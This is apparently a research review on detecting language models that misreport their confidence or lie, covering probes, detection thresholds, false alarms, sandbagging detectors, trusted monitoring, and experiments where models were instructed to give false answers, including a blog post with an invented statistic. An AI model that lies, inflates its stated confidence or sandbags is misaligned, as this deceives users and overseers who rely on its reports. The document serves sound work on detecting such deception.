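1. They ask the model which country a famous city is in. A system prompt tells it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it.
2. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.
3. They ask whether it lied in its last message, and discard cases where an honest model falsely confesses.
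4. They train a probe on the activations at the model's "yes" or "no".
5. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

Because some of the lying models confess and others deny lying, the probe cannot determine from the word "no" alone whether a model lied and must use other information in the activations.

Another detector, which Cooney and colleagues took from earlier work, needs only token probabilities. After the suspect statement, the model is given 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The detector records how much more probable "yes" is than "no" for each question and feeds the 50 differences to a classifier. The idea is that having just lied changes how a model answers other questions.

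A follow-up score of 0.9 from these detectors means that the activations resemble those of the lies in the training set. The score does not measure confidence, so subtracting it from a stated 95% would be meaningless. The training lies were all false factual claims. To catch false confidence figures attached to true answers, a researcher would have to repeat the procedure with honest and inflated figures.

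Labels cause trouble here as well. Some researchers label a training example as a lie whenever the instruction was deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often that label is right. If the model lies at rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, and the two are equally common, the label matches what the model did in a share of cases equal to

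½ [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

Labeling answers as honest or lies according to the model's instructions produces errors when the model disobeys. If it lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 80% of the time when told to lie, one label in eight is wrong, assuming equal numbers of each instruction. If the model always obeys, every label is correct, but the data can't distinguish lying from having read an instruction to lie, so a probe may learn to detect either.

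### How a model produces its stated confidence

A model could work out its stated confidence when asked, or form an estimate while answering and look it up later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating.

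In the most informative experiment, they copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the stated confidence in a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Because any transplant causes some disruption, they also swapped activations between answers of similar confidence as a control. The shifts were well beyond those in the control.

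They then blocked information from passing between certain positions in the text. With a short prompt, cutting the final position off from the line break changed the stated figure in about 21% of cases. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control did. The model seems to assess its answer immediately after finishing, store the result at the line break and retrieve it when asked for its confidence. The stored signal also holds more information about stated confidence than token probability does. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation, while six measures based on token probability together explained 10%.

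A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the line break after the answer depend only on what comes before it. If a test puts the instruction to exaggerate after the answer, those activations are the same with and without the instruction, and a probe that reads them cannot detect its effect. An instruction in the system prompt can affect them because it comes before the answer, and so can training, because it changes the weights.

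In the same study, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used probes to decode confidence at positions where changing the activations had no effect on the rating. A probe can therefore predict confidence well from a copy of the information that the model doesn't use to produce its rating.

Miao and Ungar compared a model's internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence. They prompted it for only a solution or only a confidence rating, and trained a probe on each kind of prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the stated-confidence probe explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite).

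They also showed that the direction for stated confidence affects what the model writes. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along it raised the average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 18%. They had found this direction by appending 11 different notes to the confidence question to elicit figures from very low to very high, so it at least partly represents how confident the prompt asks the model to sound.

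Separate directions are encouraging for lie detection because an instruction could change the report without changing the accuracy signal. But perpendicular directions don't guarantee this. Miao and Ungar found that when the models solved a problem and rated their confidence in the same response, pushing the stated figure harder made the solutions less accurate. Separate signals also mean that the stated figure can be far from the readout even when nobody has asked the model to misreport.

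The relationship between the signals also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar subtracted average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence, did the same for accuracy, and measured the cosine similarity between the two differences. It reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating. When a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with higher stated confidence pointed away from those associated with higher accuracy. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to reasoning interfering with the rating. That explanation is uncertain, because the joint prompt asks for the rating first, and they report taking activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning. Whatever the cause, researchers should keep the prompt format the same across conditions and ask for the answer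 and the rating separately. The experiments cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on questions with checkable answers.

The steering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues showed that models act on confidence, which suggests that these signals are not just by-products with no role in what the model does. Gemma 3 27B declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering they tried towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest towards high confidence.

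In the same study, confidence from token probabilities and confidence stated in words correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, yet each helped to predict which questions a model would decline. Activations just before the answer predicted both measures, and neither measure added much information beyond those activations. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both are partial readings of a richer internal state. Tran goes further, arguing that four readouts can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence because they disagreed in the same conversations. On either view, a "confidence gap" is always relative to a particular readout, which researchers should name when they report the gap.

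### Why a probe trained on stated confidence repeats the lie

Miao and Ungar's stated-confidence probe fitted its target much better than their accuracy probe did, but a better fit makes this kind of probe worse at catching misreports. It is trained to predict the figure the model is about to give. If the model is about to say 95% because of an instruction, a good probe also outputs 95%, so there is no gap between the probe's output and the stated figure.

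Training the probe only on honest reports doesn't solve the problem. In honest examples the model's estimate and its report rise and fall together, so the probe can learn to read either one, and there is no way to tell from the training data which it has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes the same problem for probes of factual truth. When a model complies with honest instructions, the true answer is also the answer it is supposed to give. A probe may learn to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, and it will then mark the lie as true when the model is instructed to deceive.

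The paper recommends training probes on both honest and deceptive examples, which breaks the link. For confidence, this means training the probe to predict the reference estimate, using cases where the stated figure is too high and cases where it is too low. The paper also recommends applying one fixed probe to all conditions, in addition to any probes retrained for each condition, because a retrained probe may differ from the original even if the model's activations have not changed in any relevant way.

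### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A model has answered a question, and the researcher holds the answer fixed. Under a neutral prompt, the model states a confidence of 0.85 while the readout gives 0.60. The researcher then tells the model to overstate its confidence, and later to understate it.

| Condition | Stated | Internal | Gap | Baseline-adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
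| Neutral | 0.85 | 0.60 | +0.25 | |
| Told to overstate | 0.95 | 0.58 | +0.37 | +0.12 |
| Told to understate | 0.30 | 0.59 | −0.29 | −0.54 |
| Told to overstate, and the readout moves too | 0.95 | 0.93 | +0.02 | −0.23 |

The neutral gap of 0.25 is not a misreport. The model may be overconfident in words, or the readout may run low. A detector that flagged every gap above 0.20 would accuse an honest model. The baseline-adjusted gap removes this offset:

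baseline-adjusted gap = gap under the instruction − gap under the neutral prompt

It also equals the change in the stated figure minus the change in the readout. When the model is told to overstate, the stated figure rises by 0.10 and the readout falls by 0.02, which gives +0.12. When it is told to understate, the stated figure falls by 0.55 and the readout by 0.01, which gives −0.54.

Exaggeration is harder to detect than understatement when a model is already confident. A model that normally states 0.85 can exaggerate by at most 0.15 but understate by as much as 0.85. To detect a shift of 0.12, a researcher needs a readout that varies by much less than that from one prompt to the next. A rating scale with ten categories, each 0.1 wide, is barely fine enough. Averaging over many questions helps show that an instruction has an effect, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular answer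 is misreported.

In the last row, the model again states 0.95 as instructed, but the readout has risen to 0.93. The gap is only 0.02, so the detector misses the lie. The baseline-adjusted gap of −0.23 has the wrong sign, so a detector that flags shifts in either direction would classify the model as understating its confidence.

### The assumption behind the comparison

The method works only if the instruction changes the stated confidence but not the internal readout, which may not hold in general. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B as they judged factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. It reports a change in the internal representations specific to the deceptive instruction. The models had to answer "True" or "False", so this is evidence about factual lies rather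 than misreported confidence.

The nearest experiment on confidence comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than a given percentage sure, and varied the percentage. They could predict whether the model would answer by combining the percentage with the model's confidence measured earlier, without this instruction. Confidence measured under the instruction predicted the choice almost by itself, because it already reflected the instruction. They conclude that the model's underlying estimate stayed much the same and that the instruction changed the decision. But someone with only the second measurement would have seen the model's confidence change. Although GPT-4o was following a rule about when to answer and was not misreporting anything, the same thing could happen to a readout taken while a model follows an order to exaggerate.

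When the readout does move, the figures alone don't show why. The instruction may have contaminated the readout while the model's estimate stayed at 0.60. Or the prompt may have raised the model's estimate to 0.95, in which case the stated figure is honest and the detector is right to pass it. Bets like those described earlier can help distinguish the two cases.

The simplest precaution is to take the readout where the instruction can't affect it, either in a new conversation or at a position before the instruction appears. In the last row of the example, P(True) in a new conversation might still be 0.60. The gap would then be 0.35 and the baseline-adjusted gap +0.10, which would make the misreport visible again. However, this readout also excludes any real evidence in the original prompt. If the prompt had included a document that confirmed the answer, the model would be right to raise its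 figure, but the comparison would wrongly flag the increase as a misreport.

A new conversation removes an instruction but not the effects of training. If fine-tuning taught a model to inflate its confidence, the same weights produce both the stated figure and the P(True) used to check it. A neutral baseline is also harder to obtain. If the model inflates only in response to a trigger, a researcher can leave the trigger out, but if it always inflates, the researcher needs a copy of the model from before the training.

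## Ruling out ordinary miscalibration and false alarms

Language models often state a confidence that differs from their internal signals even when nobody has told or trained them to misreport it. Researchers therefore need to know how large these gaps are in ordinary use and to make comparisons whose results ordinary miscalibration can't explain.

### Gaps in models nobody told to lie

In the broadest measurement, Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks and two tasks with free-form answers. On the classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared that rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The correlation between the two, measured separately for each model, task and prompt, averaged only 0.135. At that level, one accounts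 for about 2% of the variation in the other.

The correlation is low partly because the ratings bunch together. Smaller base models, which have had no training in following instructions, mostly gave ratings around 8 or 10. Instruction-tuned models often had internal probabilities close to 1 as well. When neither the ratings nor the probabilities vary much, their correlation can be low even if they are close, so Zhang and colleagues also measured the distance between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.27 for instruction-tuned models and 0.24 for base models.

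They also compared stated confidence with accuracy, using expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The error was 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for base models. Asking models to base their ratings on their final-layer probabilities did not bring the ratings significantly closer to those probabilities. This suggests that the models were unable to report the probabilities, rather than withholding them.

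In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that forecasts news events and states a probability for each. Forecasts it stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those it stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time. A probe on its activations had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

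The model may simply have been overconfident, and these results don't establish that it knows something it isn't saying, as the paper's title suggests it does. The probe and the stated probabilities were about equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better only in calibration, and the researchers had trained it to match outcomes.

Similar probes on two general-purpose models cut the calibration error from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air. They also ranked forecasts better than the stated probabilities did. After the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning had revealed the answer or the probability, the ranking advantage was clear only for GLM-4.5-Air. Its activations seem to contain information about correctness that its stated probability doesn't reflect, but this doesn't show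 that the model was concealing anything.

Sarfati and colleagues also call their probes lie detectors, but for a different reason. They removed one news article at a time from the forecasting model's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated forecast by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation. The probe's estimate still tended to move in the same direction as the forecast, so the probe had picked up an influence that the reasoning didn't mention. Nobody had told the model to hide that influence, and the stated forecast reflected it.

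In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that push stated confidence up. They asked two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, factual questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers over low ones, then replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one and measured again. They focused on cases where the right answer made the model much less confident, and traced the difference to particular connections. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74 to 79% of the preference for high numbers in those cases.

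Many of the same components appeared on all three question sets, and they responded to the answer in the conversation largely regardless of whether it was correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these components may make the models highly confident by default. Weakening them reduced Qwen's calibration error on one question set from 0.492 to 0.111. A model can achieve a low calibration error by giving every answer the same figure, provided the figure matches its overall accuracy, so this reduction doesn't show that Qwen then reported a better private estimate. But it does mean that a network can contain components that inflate confidence even when nobody has asked it to exaggerate, and a probe that picked up these components would flag ordinary overconfidence.

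*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* found that four families of models stated more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.28 to 0.36, meaning that a correct answer received the higher confidence in only about a third of comparisons with a fabrication. The entropy of the token probabilities did better, with an AUROC of 0.757. The paper attributes the higher confidence in fabrications to training that rewards fluent text and doesn't teach a model to match its confidence to its accuracy. Some models may also have reported how committed they were to an answer instead of how likely they believed it was to be correct, since the question was "How confident are you in this answer?"

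Invented citations were an exception, because the models stated them confidently and also assigned them high token probabilities. A detector that compares stated and internal confidence would find no gap and would not flag the citation. That is correct for a detector of misreported confidence, even though the citation is false.

### Why a probe and an output can disagree

Researchers had this argument earlier about factual answers. By 2023, several studies had found that probes could identify true statements slightly more reliably than the models' own outputs, and some people concluded that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that conclusion on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of factual questions. They compared the probability each model gave to an answer with a probe's estimate that the answer was correct, and they distinguished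 three kinds of disagreement:

- Confabulation: the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- Deception: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- Heterogeneity: the output is more accurate on some questions and the probe on others.

Liu and colleagues used the word "deception" to match earlier work and did not claim that the models intended anything. The disagreement they called deception was rare on two of the three question sets. It was more common on the third, CREAK, which consists of true and false claims, but the probe also made many mistakes there. GPT-J's outputs were right only 50.4% of the time on CREAK, about the same as guessing, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. The researchers think a better prompt would probably have changed the results on CREAK, in which case some of the apparent deception came from a badly posed question.

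Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers, which is unsurprising because the researchers had trained the probes on many labelled examples and given the models none. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three sets. The outputs also contained information that the probe lacked. On science questions, GPT-J's outputs were right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two was right 90.5%.

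GPT2-XL and GPT-J are far weaker than current models, so their low rate of deception-type disagreement is weak evidence about models today, but the three categories are still useful. For a confidence figure, the equivalent of confabulation is a stated 95% with a readout near 50%. A detector of exaggeration looks for this same pattern, which an overconfident but honest model also produces.

### Comparisons that could show a misreport

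A raw gap is therefore not evidence of intent. To get that evidence, a researcher has to change only the reason to misreport and measure how the gap changes. The baseline-adjusted gap is this change.

The answer and its place in the conversation also have to stay the same. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models a question with a possible answer, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for phrases such as "very high".

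A readout taken in a new conversation may place the model's answer in a user's message. If a model states 85% confidence in its own answer, but P(True) for the same answer in a user's message is 0.69, the change of position could explain the whole gap. Researchers can correct for this by taking the readout in the same layout for answers the model gave under a neutral prompt.

A more convincing comparison uses some instructions that give the model a reason to overstate its confidence and others that give it a reason to understate it. Ordinary overconfidence raises stated confidence under both. If the model's stated confidence in a fixed answer rises under the first kind and falls under the second, while a readout that the instructions can't affect doesn't change, overconfidence can't explain the pattern.

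If a developer's training process rewards answers that sound sure, the resulting overconfidence might count as a trained policy of misreporting. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version does not settle the question, because instruction tuning changes the internal signals too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it raised the calibration error of the models' answer probabilities by 13 percentage points on average. If a model's internal and stated confidence have both risen, it may have become overconfident without learning to exaggerate. The case for a misreport would be much stronger if training raised the model's stated confidence while it kept betting, or declining questions, according to its old estimate.

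*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes detecting hidden abilities by asking a model the same question in several wordings. A model that lacks an ability should be confused in a consistent way, while a model that feigns inability has to choose how to appear weak each time, so its choices should vary. The method might also help test whether a model that claims to be unsure is lying, but an honest model's confidence also varies with wording, so a researcher would first have to measure that variation.

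### Setting the threshold

Researchers usually set a detector's threshold by running the detector on many honest answers and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed. A small change in this procedure can greatly change the result.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a deception probe with a reported detection rate of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe scores every token in a reply and averages the scores. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold differently from the paper's description. The code used the score that 1% of all tokens in the honest replies exceeded, when it should have used the score that 1% of the honest replies' averages exceeded. Correcting this lowered detection on a test set of role-played deception from 96% to 73.2%.

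The correction changed only the threshold, so the new threshold must have been higher, and the old one must have flagged more than 1% of the honest replies. Short replies could cause this kind of error. A three-word reply with a high average counts as much as any other reply when the threshold is set by reply, but it adds very little to a pool of tokens that comes mostly from long replies.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which honest answers are used to set the threshold. A threshold that flags 1% of honest replies to ordinary requests may flag a much larger share of honest replies to hard questions. *Epistemic Observability* gives a similar warning about its entropy thresholds, which were based on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. It advises users to set new thresholds with data from their own field.

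A detector of misreported confidence may need several thresholds even for one model. The probabilities stated by Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model were nearly calibrated below 0.5, but its forecasts at 0.75 came true 31 percentage points less often than stated. If a researcher compared its stated probabilities with those from a well-calibrated probe, the average gap for honest forecasts would be about 31 points at 0.75 and almost zero at 0.40. A detector that flagged every gap above 25 points would flag many honest forecasts at 0.75 and could miss a substantial exaggeration from 0.20 to 0.40. A better detector would compare each gap with the gaps for honest answers that have similar stated probabilities.

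A high AUROC does not guarantee that a usable threshold exists for the lies that matter. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models, pooling instructed and uninstructed lies. At the paper's threshold, the detectors flagged only 9% and 2% of the uninstructed lies.

### When a detector learns which model is speaking

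A detector can also score well by picking up some other difference between the honest and dishonest examples, such as which model wrote them. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez et al.) tested whether detectors trained to separate deceptive from honest text could catch sandbagging. The detection rate was 89% in an evaluation that mixed different models, but 2% when the honest and sandbagged answers came from the same model.

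The probes had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by showing that the probes could also tell apart honest answers from two different models with high accuracy. This evidence concerns hidden abilities, but a study of confidence could easily repeat the mistake by comparing an ordinary model with one fine-tuned to exaggerate its confidence. A detector could then succeed by recognising the fine-tuned model's style, without using the confidence figures.

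Lin and colleagues found a related problem in trusted monitoring, in which a model that researchers trust reads another model's work and rates how suspicious it looks. The monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. Honest mistakes would therefore cause many false alarms. To check a confidence detector for the same fault, a researcher would need the same proportion of right answers among the honest confidence reports as among the misreported ones.

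### False alarms when misreports are rare

Even a detector with a correctly set threshold can produce mostly false alarms. As an illustration, suppose a model gives 100,000 answers and deliberately misreports its confidence in 100 of them. A detector catches 90% of the misreports and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 honest answers. It raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

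90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common misreports are. If 10,000 of the 100,000 answers were misreports, the same detector would raise 9,000 true alarms and 900 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be correct.

An error in the threshold also matters more when misreports are rare. If the real false-positive rate in the original example were 3%, the detector would raise 2,997 false alarms, and only 2.9% of its alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the rate would have to be about 0.09%. That is hard to verify with a small test, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 honest answers could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

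Adding a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, both would flag 81 misreports and about 10 honest answers. But if ordinary overconfidence causes the false alarms, two detectors that look for a gap will tend to flag the same honest answers.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. When a model's stated confidence is high but its internal confidence is low, Zhang and colleagues recommend flagging the answer, declining to use it or sampling more answers. These responses make sense even if the model is honest, because the answer is doubtful either way. Accusing the model of misreporting on purpose requires much stronger evidence.

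### Controls for a credible test

A credible test needs several kinds of honest answers, each of which resembles a misreport in some way:

| Honest answers in the test | What a detector may be reacting to if it flags them |
|---|---|
| Overconfident answers under a neutral prompt | Ordinary miscalibration |
| Wrong answers with an honest figure | Incorrectness |
| Answers from a different honest model | The model's identity |
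| Accurate figures under a prompt worded like the dishonest one | The prompt's wording |
| Accurate figures from a model that disobeyed an order to misreport | The instruction |
| Answers from a model fine-tuned for something harmless | Signs of fine-tuning |

Differences in prompt wording can let a probe score well without detecting lies. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers on science and history questions (AUROC 1.000). But every prompt for a lie opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

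A detector may also react to the instruction itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested this by inserting replies that stated nothing about the fact in question, so none of them could be a lie. Probes could still detect whether the model had been instructed to be honest or to deceive. The equivalent test for confidence would use replies that contain no confidence figure.

Tests on fine-tuned models should include harmless fine-tuned models as controls. Without them, a detector that flags any unusual training will appear to detect dishonesty. Taylor and colleagues had one team build models and another try to identify which were sandbagging. The first team trained in behaviours that made probes raise false alarms.

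The misreports should vary as well. On a question with two options, the true answer is always the opposite of the lie, so a probe can seem to read the model's belief when it is only reading the output and reversing it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) found that a probe of this kind scored 0.985. Similarly, if every exaggeration in a confidence test added 30 points, a probe could recover the model's actual confidence by reading the stated figure and subtracting 30.

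The same paper controls for the effect of trying a probe on every layer of a network and publishing the best score. With dozens of layers, one may do well by chance. To see how high a score chance alone could produce, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the labels, searched all the layers again and recorded the best score. They also chose the layer using one part of the data and measured its performance on another.

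Finally, the test should include kinds of lies that the detector was not trained on. Researchers at Anthropic obtained lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to judge whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies in the training data, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the kinds the researchers had held back.

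## Tests on models told to overstate certainty or to lie

The simplest way to make a language model misreport is to ask it to. Most researchers who do this ask for a false answer and then look at how confident the model says it is in that answer. Their results are evidence about using confidence ratings to detect factual lies. Far fewer researchers ask a model to keep its answer and change only the confidence it reports.

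### Five prompts and two ratings

Asad and colleagues put the same questions to three open models under five system prompts. The prompts vary the answer the model should give and the way it should deliver it:

| Condition | Answer requested | Delivery requested |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Whatever the model arrives at | None specified |
| Persuasive | The answer it believes is correct | As confident and persuasive as possible |
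| Plain falsehood | A factually incorrect one | Plain, with no added authority |
| Credible falsehood | A factually incorrect one | Honest in appearance |
| Inflated falsehood | A factually incorrect one | Honest in appearance, with maximum certainty |

In every condition the model rated its answer twice, once for commitment and once for reported belief. The researchers scored each of the ten categories at its midpoint, so 0.05 is the lowest possible rating and 0.95 the highest.

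The questions came from three sets. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 scenarios with one ethical and one unethical option. DeceptionBench supplied 300 scenarios in which the model has a reason to mislead someone, for example as a salesperson selling counterfeit fashion. MASK supplied 334 items about known facts and disinformation. The models were Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash.

A model told to answer falsely may refuse, or may answer falsely and admit it. Asad and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-Nano read each question, reasoning trace and reply, and flag replies meant to mislead. Human annotators agreed with 94% of its flags, and it flagged 89% of the replies they called deceptive. Three other models given the same instructions agreed with it on only 70 to 82% of 600 sampled replies, so the labels are somewhat noisy. On ThoughtCrime, GPT-5-Nano flagged 64 to 100% of replies to the three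 falsehood prompts and at most 1% of replies to the other two.

### Commitment rises while reported belief stays low

One MASK item is a request for an enthusiastic blog post arguing that birds are government surveillance devices. Under the plain falsehood prompt, GPT-OSS wrote the post, including an invented statistic about a decline in bird sightings. It rated its commitment at 0.65 and its belief at 0.05.

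Adding a demand for maximum certainty widened this kind of split. These are the average ratings on ThoughtCrime, for unflagged replies to the neutral prompt and flagged replies to two of the falsehood prompts:

| Model | Rating | Neutral | Credible falsehood | Inflated falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Commitment | 0.836 | 0.438 | 0.850 |
| | Reported belief | 0.896 | 0.073 | 0.054 |
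| GPT-OSS-20B | Commitment | 0.765 | 0.458 | 0.655 |
| | Reported belief | 0.885 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Commitment | 0.684 | 0.444 | 0.645 |
| | Reported belief | 0.848 | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The demand for certainty raised Qwen's commitment to its lies from 0.438 to 0.850, about the same as its commitment to honest answers, so the commitment rating alone could not distinguish the two. Across all nine pairings of model and question set, the demand raised commitment by 0.14 to 0.41 and moved reported belief by at most 0.035.

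Human ratings of how confident a reply sounded correlated weakly with the model's commitment (0.32). In another comparison, people read two deceptive replies to the same prompt, without seeing the ratings, and judged which was more likely to influence them. Excluding ties, they picked the reply with the higher commitment 37 times out of 47. One reply in each pair came from a fine-tuned version of Qwen, so the two may have differed in other ways besides commitment.

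The stability of reported belief is the more important result for detection, but it calls for some caution. The monitor flagged a reply as an instructed lie only if the reasoning contained clear evidence that the model recognised the falsehood, and such replies will tend to have low belief ratings. The researchers removed both ratings from the reply before the monitor read it, but they left the reasoning intact. In the birds example, the reasoning includes GPT-OSS choosing the category "Almost certainly incorrect". The researchers instructed the monitor not to infer deception from low self-reported belief alone, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

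The wording of the demand for certainty also matters, because a model could reasonably have applied it only to the commitment rating. The demand was for "the highest confidence category you can justify", and the output format labelled the commitment rating "Confidence" and the belief rating "Truth Confidence". The question about belief also asked for the model's best estimate of the truth. So every falsehood prompt told the model to lie in its answer and also asked it to be truthful about that answer.

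The test worked because the models mostly answered honestly when asked about their beliefs. It would fail on a model that lied about those too. Asad and colleagues did not test models ordered to inflate the belief rating itself, which would bear most directly on misreported confidence.

### The same answers in a new conversation

A model told to answer incorrectly might rate its answer "almost certainly incorrect" just because the prompt asked for an incorrect answer. Asad and colleagues collected ratings in a new conversation without the instruction to lie, which tests for this effect.

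On ThoughtCrime, Qwen and GPT-OSS again gave average belief ratings of 0.050 to 0.054 and put 97 to 100% of the answers in the lowest category. GLM's ratings rose by 0.08 to 0.15, to no more than about 0.25. On the other two sets, most ratings also rose, but 59 to 90% of the answers stayed in the lowest category. So for most of these lies, the low rating did not just reflect the prompt.

ThoughtCrime is an odd choice for measuring belief, though, because its questions are about what someone should do, and the reference answer is the ethical option. When a model rates the unethical option as "almost certainly incorrect", the rating may reflect disapproval of the advice rather than doubt about a fact. MASK's known-facts items are better for measuring belief, and the fresh ratings were somewhat less extreme on MASK as a whole than on ThoughtCrime.

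Asking for the rating in a new conversation also relies on the model's cooperation, since a model with a lasting reason to hide its doubts could give the same false rating in any conversation.

### How much of the detection comes from the prompt

Asad and colleagues treated a low reported-belief rating as a sign of deception. With all five conditions pooled, this detector's AUROC on ThoughtCrime was 0.951 for Qwen, 0.978 for GLM and 0.992 for GPT-OSS. Pooled AUROCs on the other two question sets ranged from 0.80 to 0.91.

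They warn that these scores may partly measure which prompt the model received, and their published flag rates show how serious this is. GPT-OSS gave about 198 unflagged replies on ThoughtCrime, and all but three were responses to the neutral or persuasive prompt. Imagine a detector that ignores the reply and flags everything written under a falsehood prompt. It would catch every lie and wrongly flag three honest replies, which gives an AUROC of

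½ (1 + 195/198) = 0.992

This equals the belief ratings' score, so GPT-OSS's result on ThoughtCrime gives no evidence that the ratings do more than reveal which prompt the model was given. The same calculation gives about 0.86 for Qwen and 0.94 for GLM, and the belief ratings scored higher than that for both models. Within the neutral and persuasive conditions, where no prompt asked for a falsehood, the belief ratings still scored between 0.72 and 0.88 for those two models.

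Token probability was much less consistent. As a detector on the pooled ThoughtCrime replies, it scored 0.83 for GPT-OSS, 0.68 for GLM and 0.53 for Qwen. On DeceptionBench it scored 0.86 for GPT-OSS but 0.40 for GLM, so GLM's lies tended to have more predictable wording than its honest replies. On ThoughtCrime, telling the models to lie lowered the average token probability for GPT-OSS and GLM but raised it for Qwen.

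For the words of the final answer alone, Qwen's average probability fell from 0.973 under the neutral prompt to between 0.767 and 0.853 under the falsehood prompts. The other two models' averages stayed within 0.01 of their neutral values, and the researchers could locate the answer in only 58 to 73% of GLM's replies. When the prompt demanded maximum certainty, token probability changed by at most 0.012, while commitment rose sharply.

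Asad and colleagues also asked Qwen and GPT-OSS whether finished replies were deceptive, then trained a probe on the activations just before each verdict. The probe separated the replies the models called deceptive from the rest with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. When applied to activations recorded while the models were writing, the same probe ranked the deceptive reply above the honest one in 66 to 69% of pairs. This is not clearly better than chance, because one in 20 random directions scored at least 73% on Qwen and 82% on GPT-OSS.

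The researchers therefore found a readable signal when the models judged a reply, but could not show that it was present while the models wrote one. They averaged activations over the whole response, and a few components dominated that average, the largest of which tracked response length. This could have hidden a weak signal. For now, the evidence from these models favours asking a second question over monitoring the lie as it is written.

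### Whether a deceptive instruction changes the representation of truth

A readout of a model's internal state while it lies is reliable only if the instruction to lie doesn't change what is being read. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* reports internal changes relevant to this condition for true-or-false judgments, but not for degrees of confidence.

The models labelled statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false under honest, neutral and dishonest prompts. The dishonest prompt began by calling the model "a dishonest AI assistant". The instruction to lie reduced accuracy much more in some models than in others. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest prompt and 10% under the dishonest one, while Mistral-7B's accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

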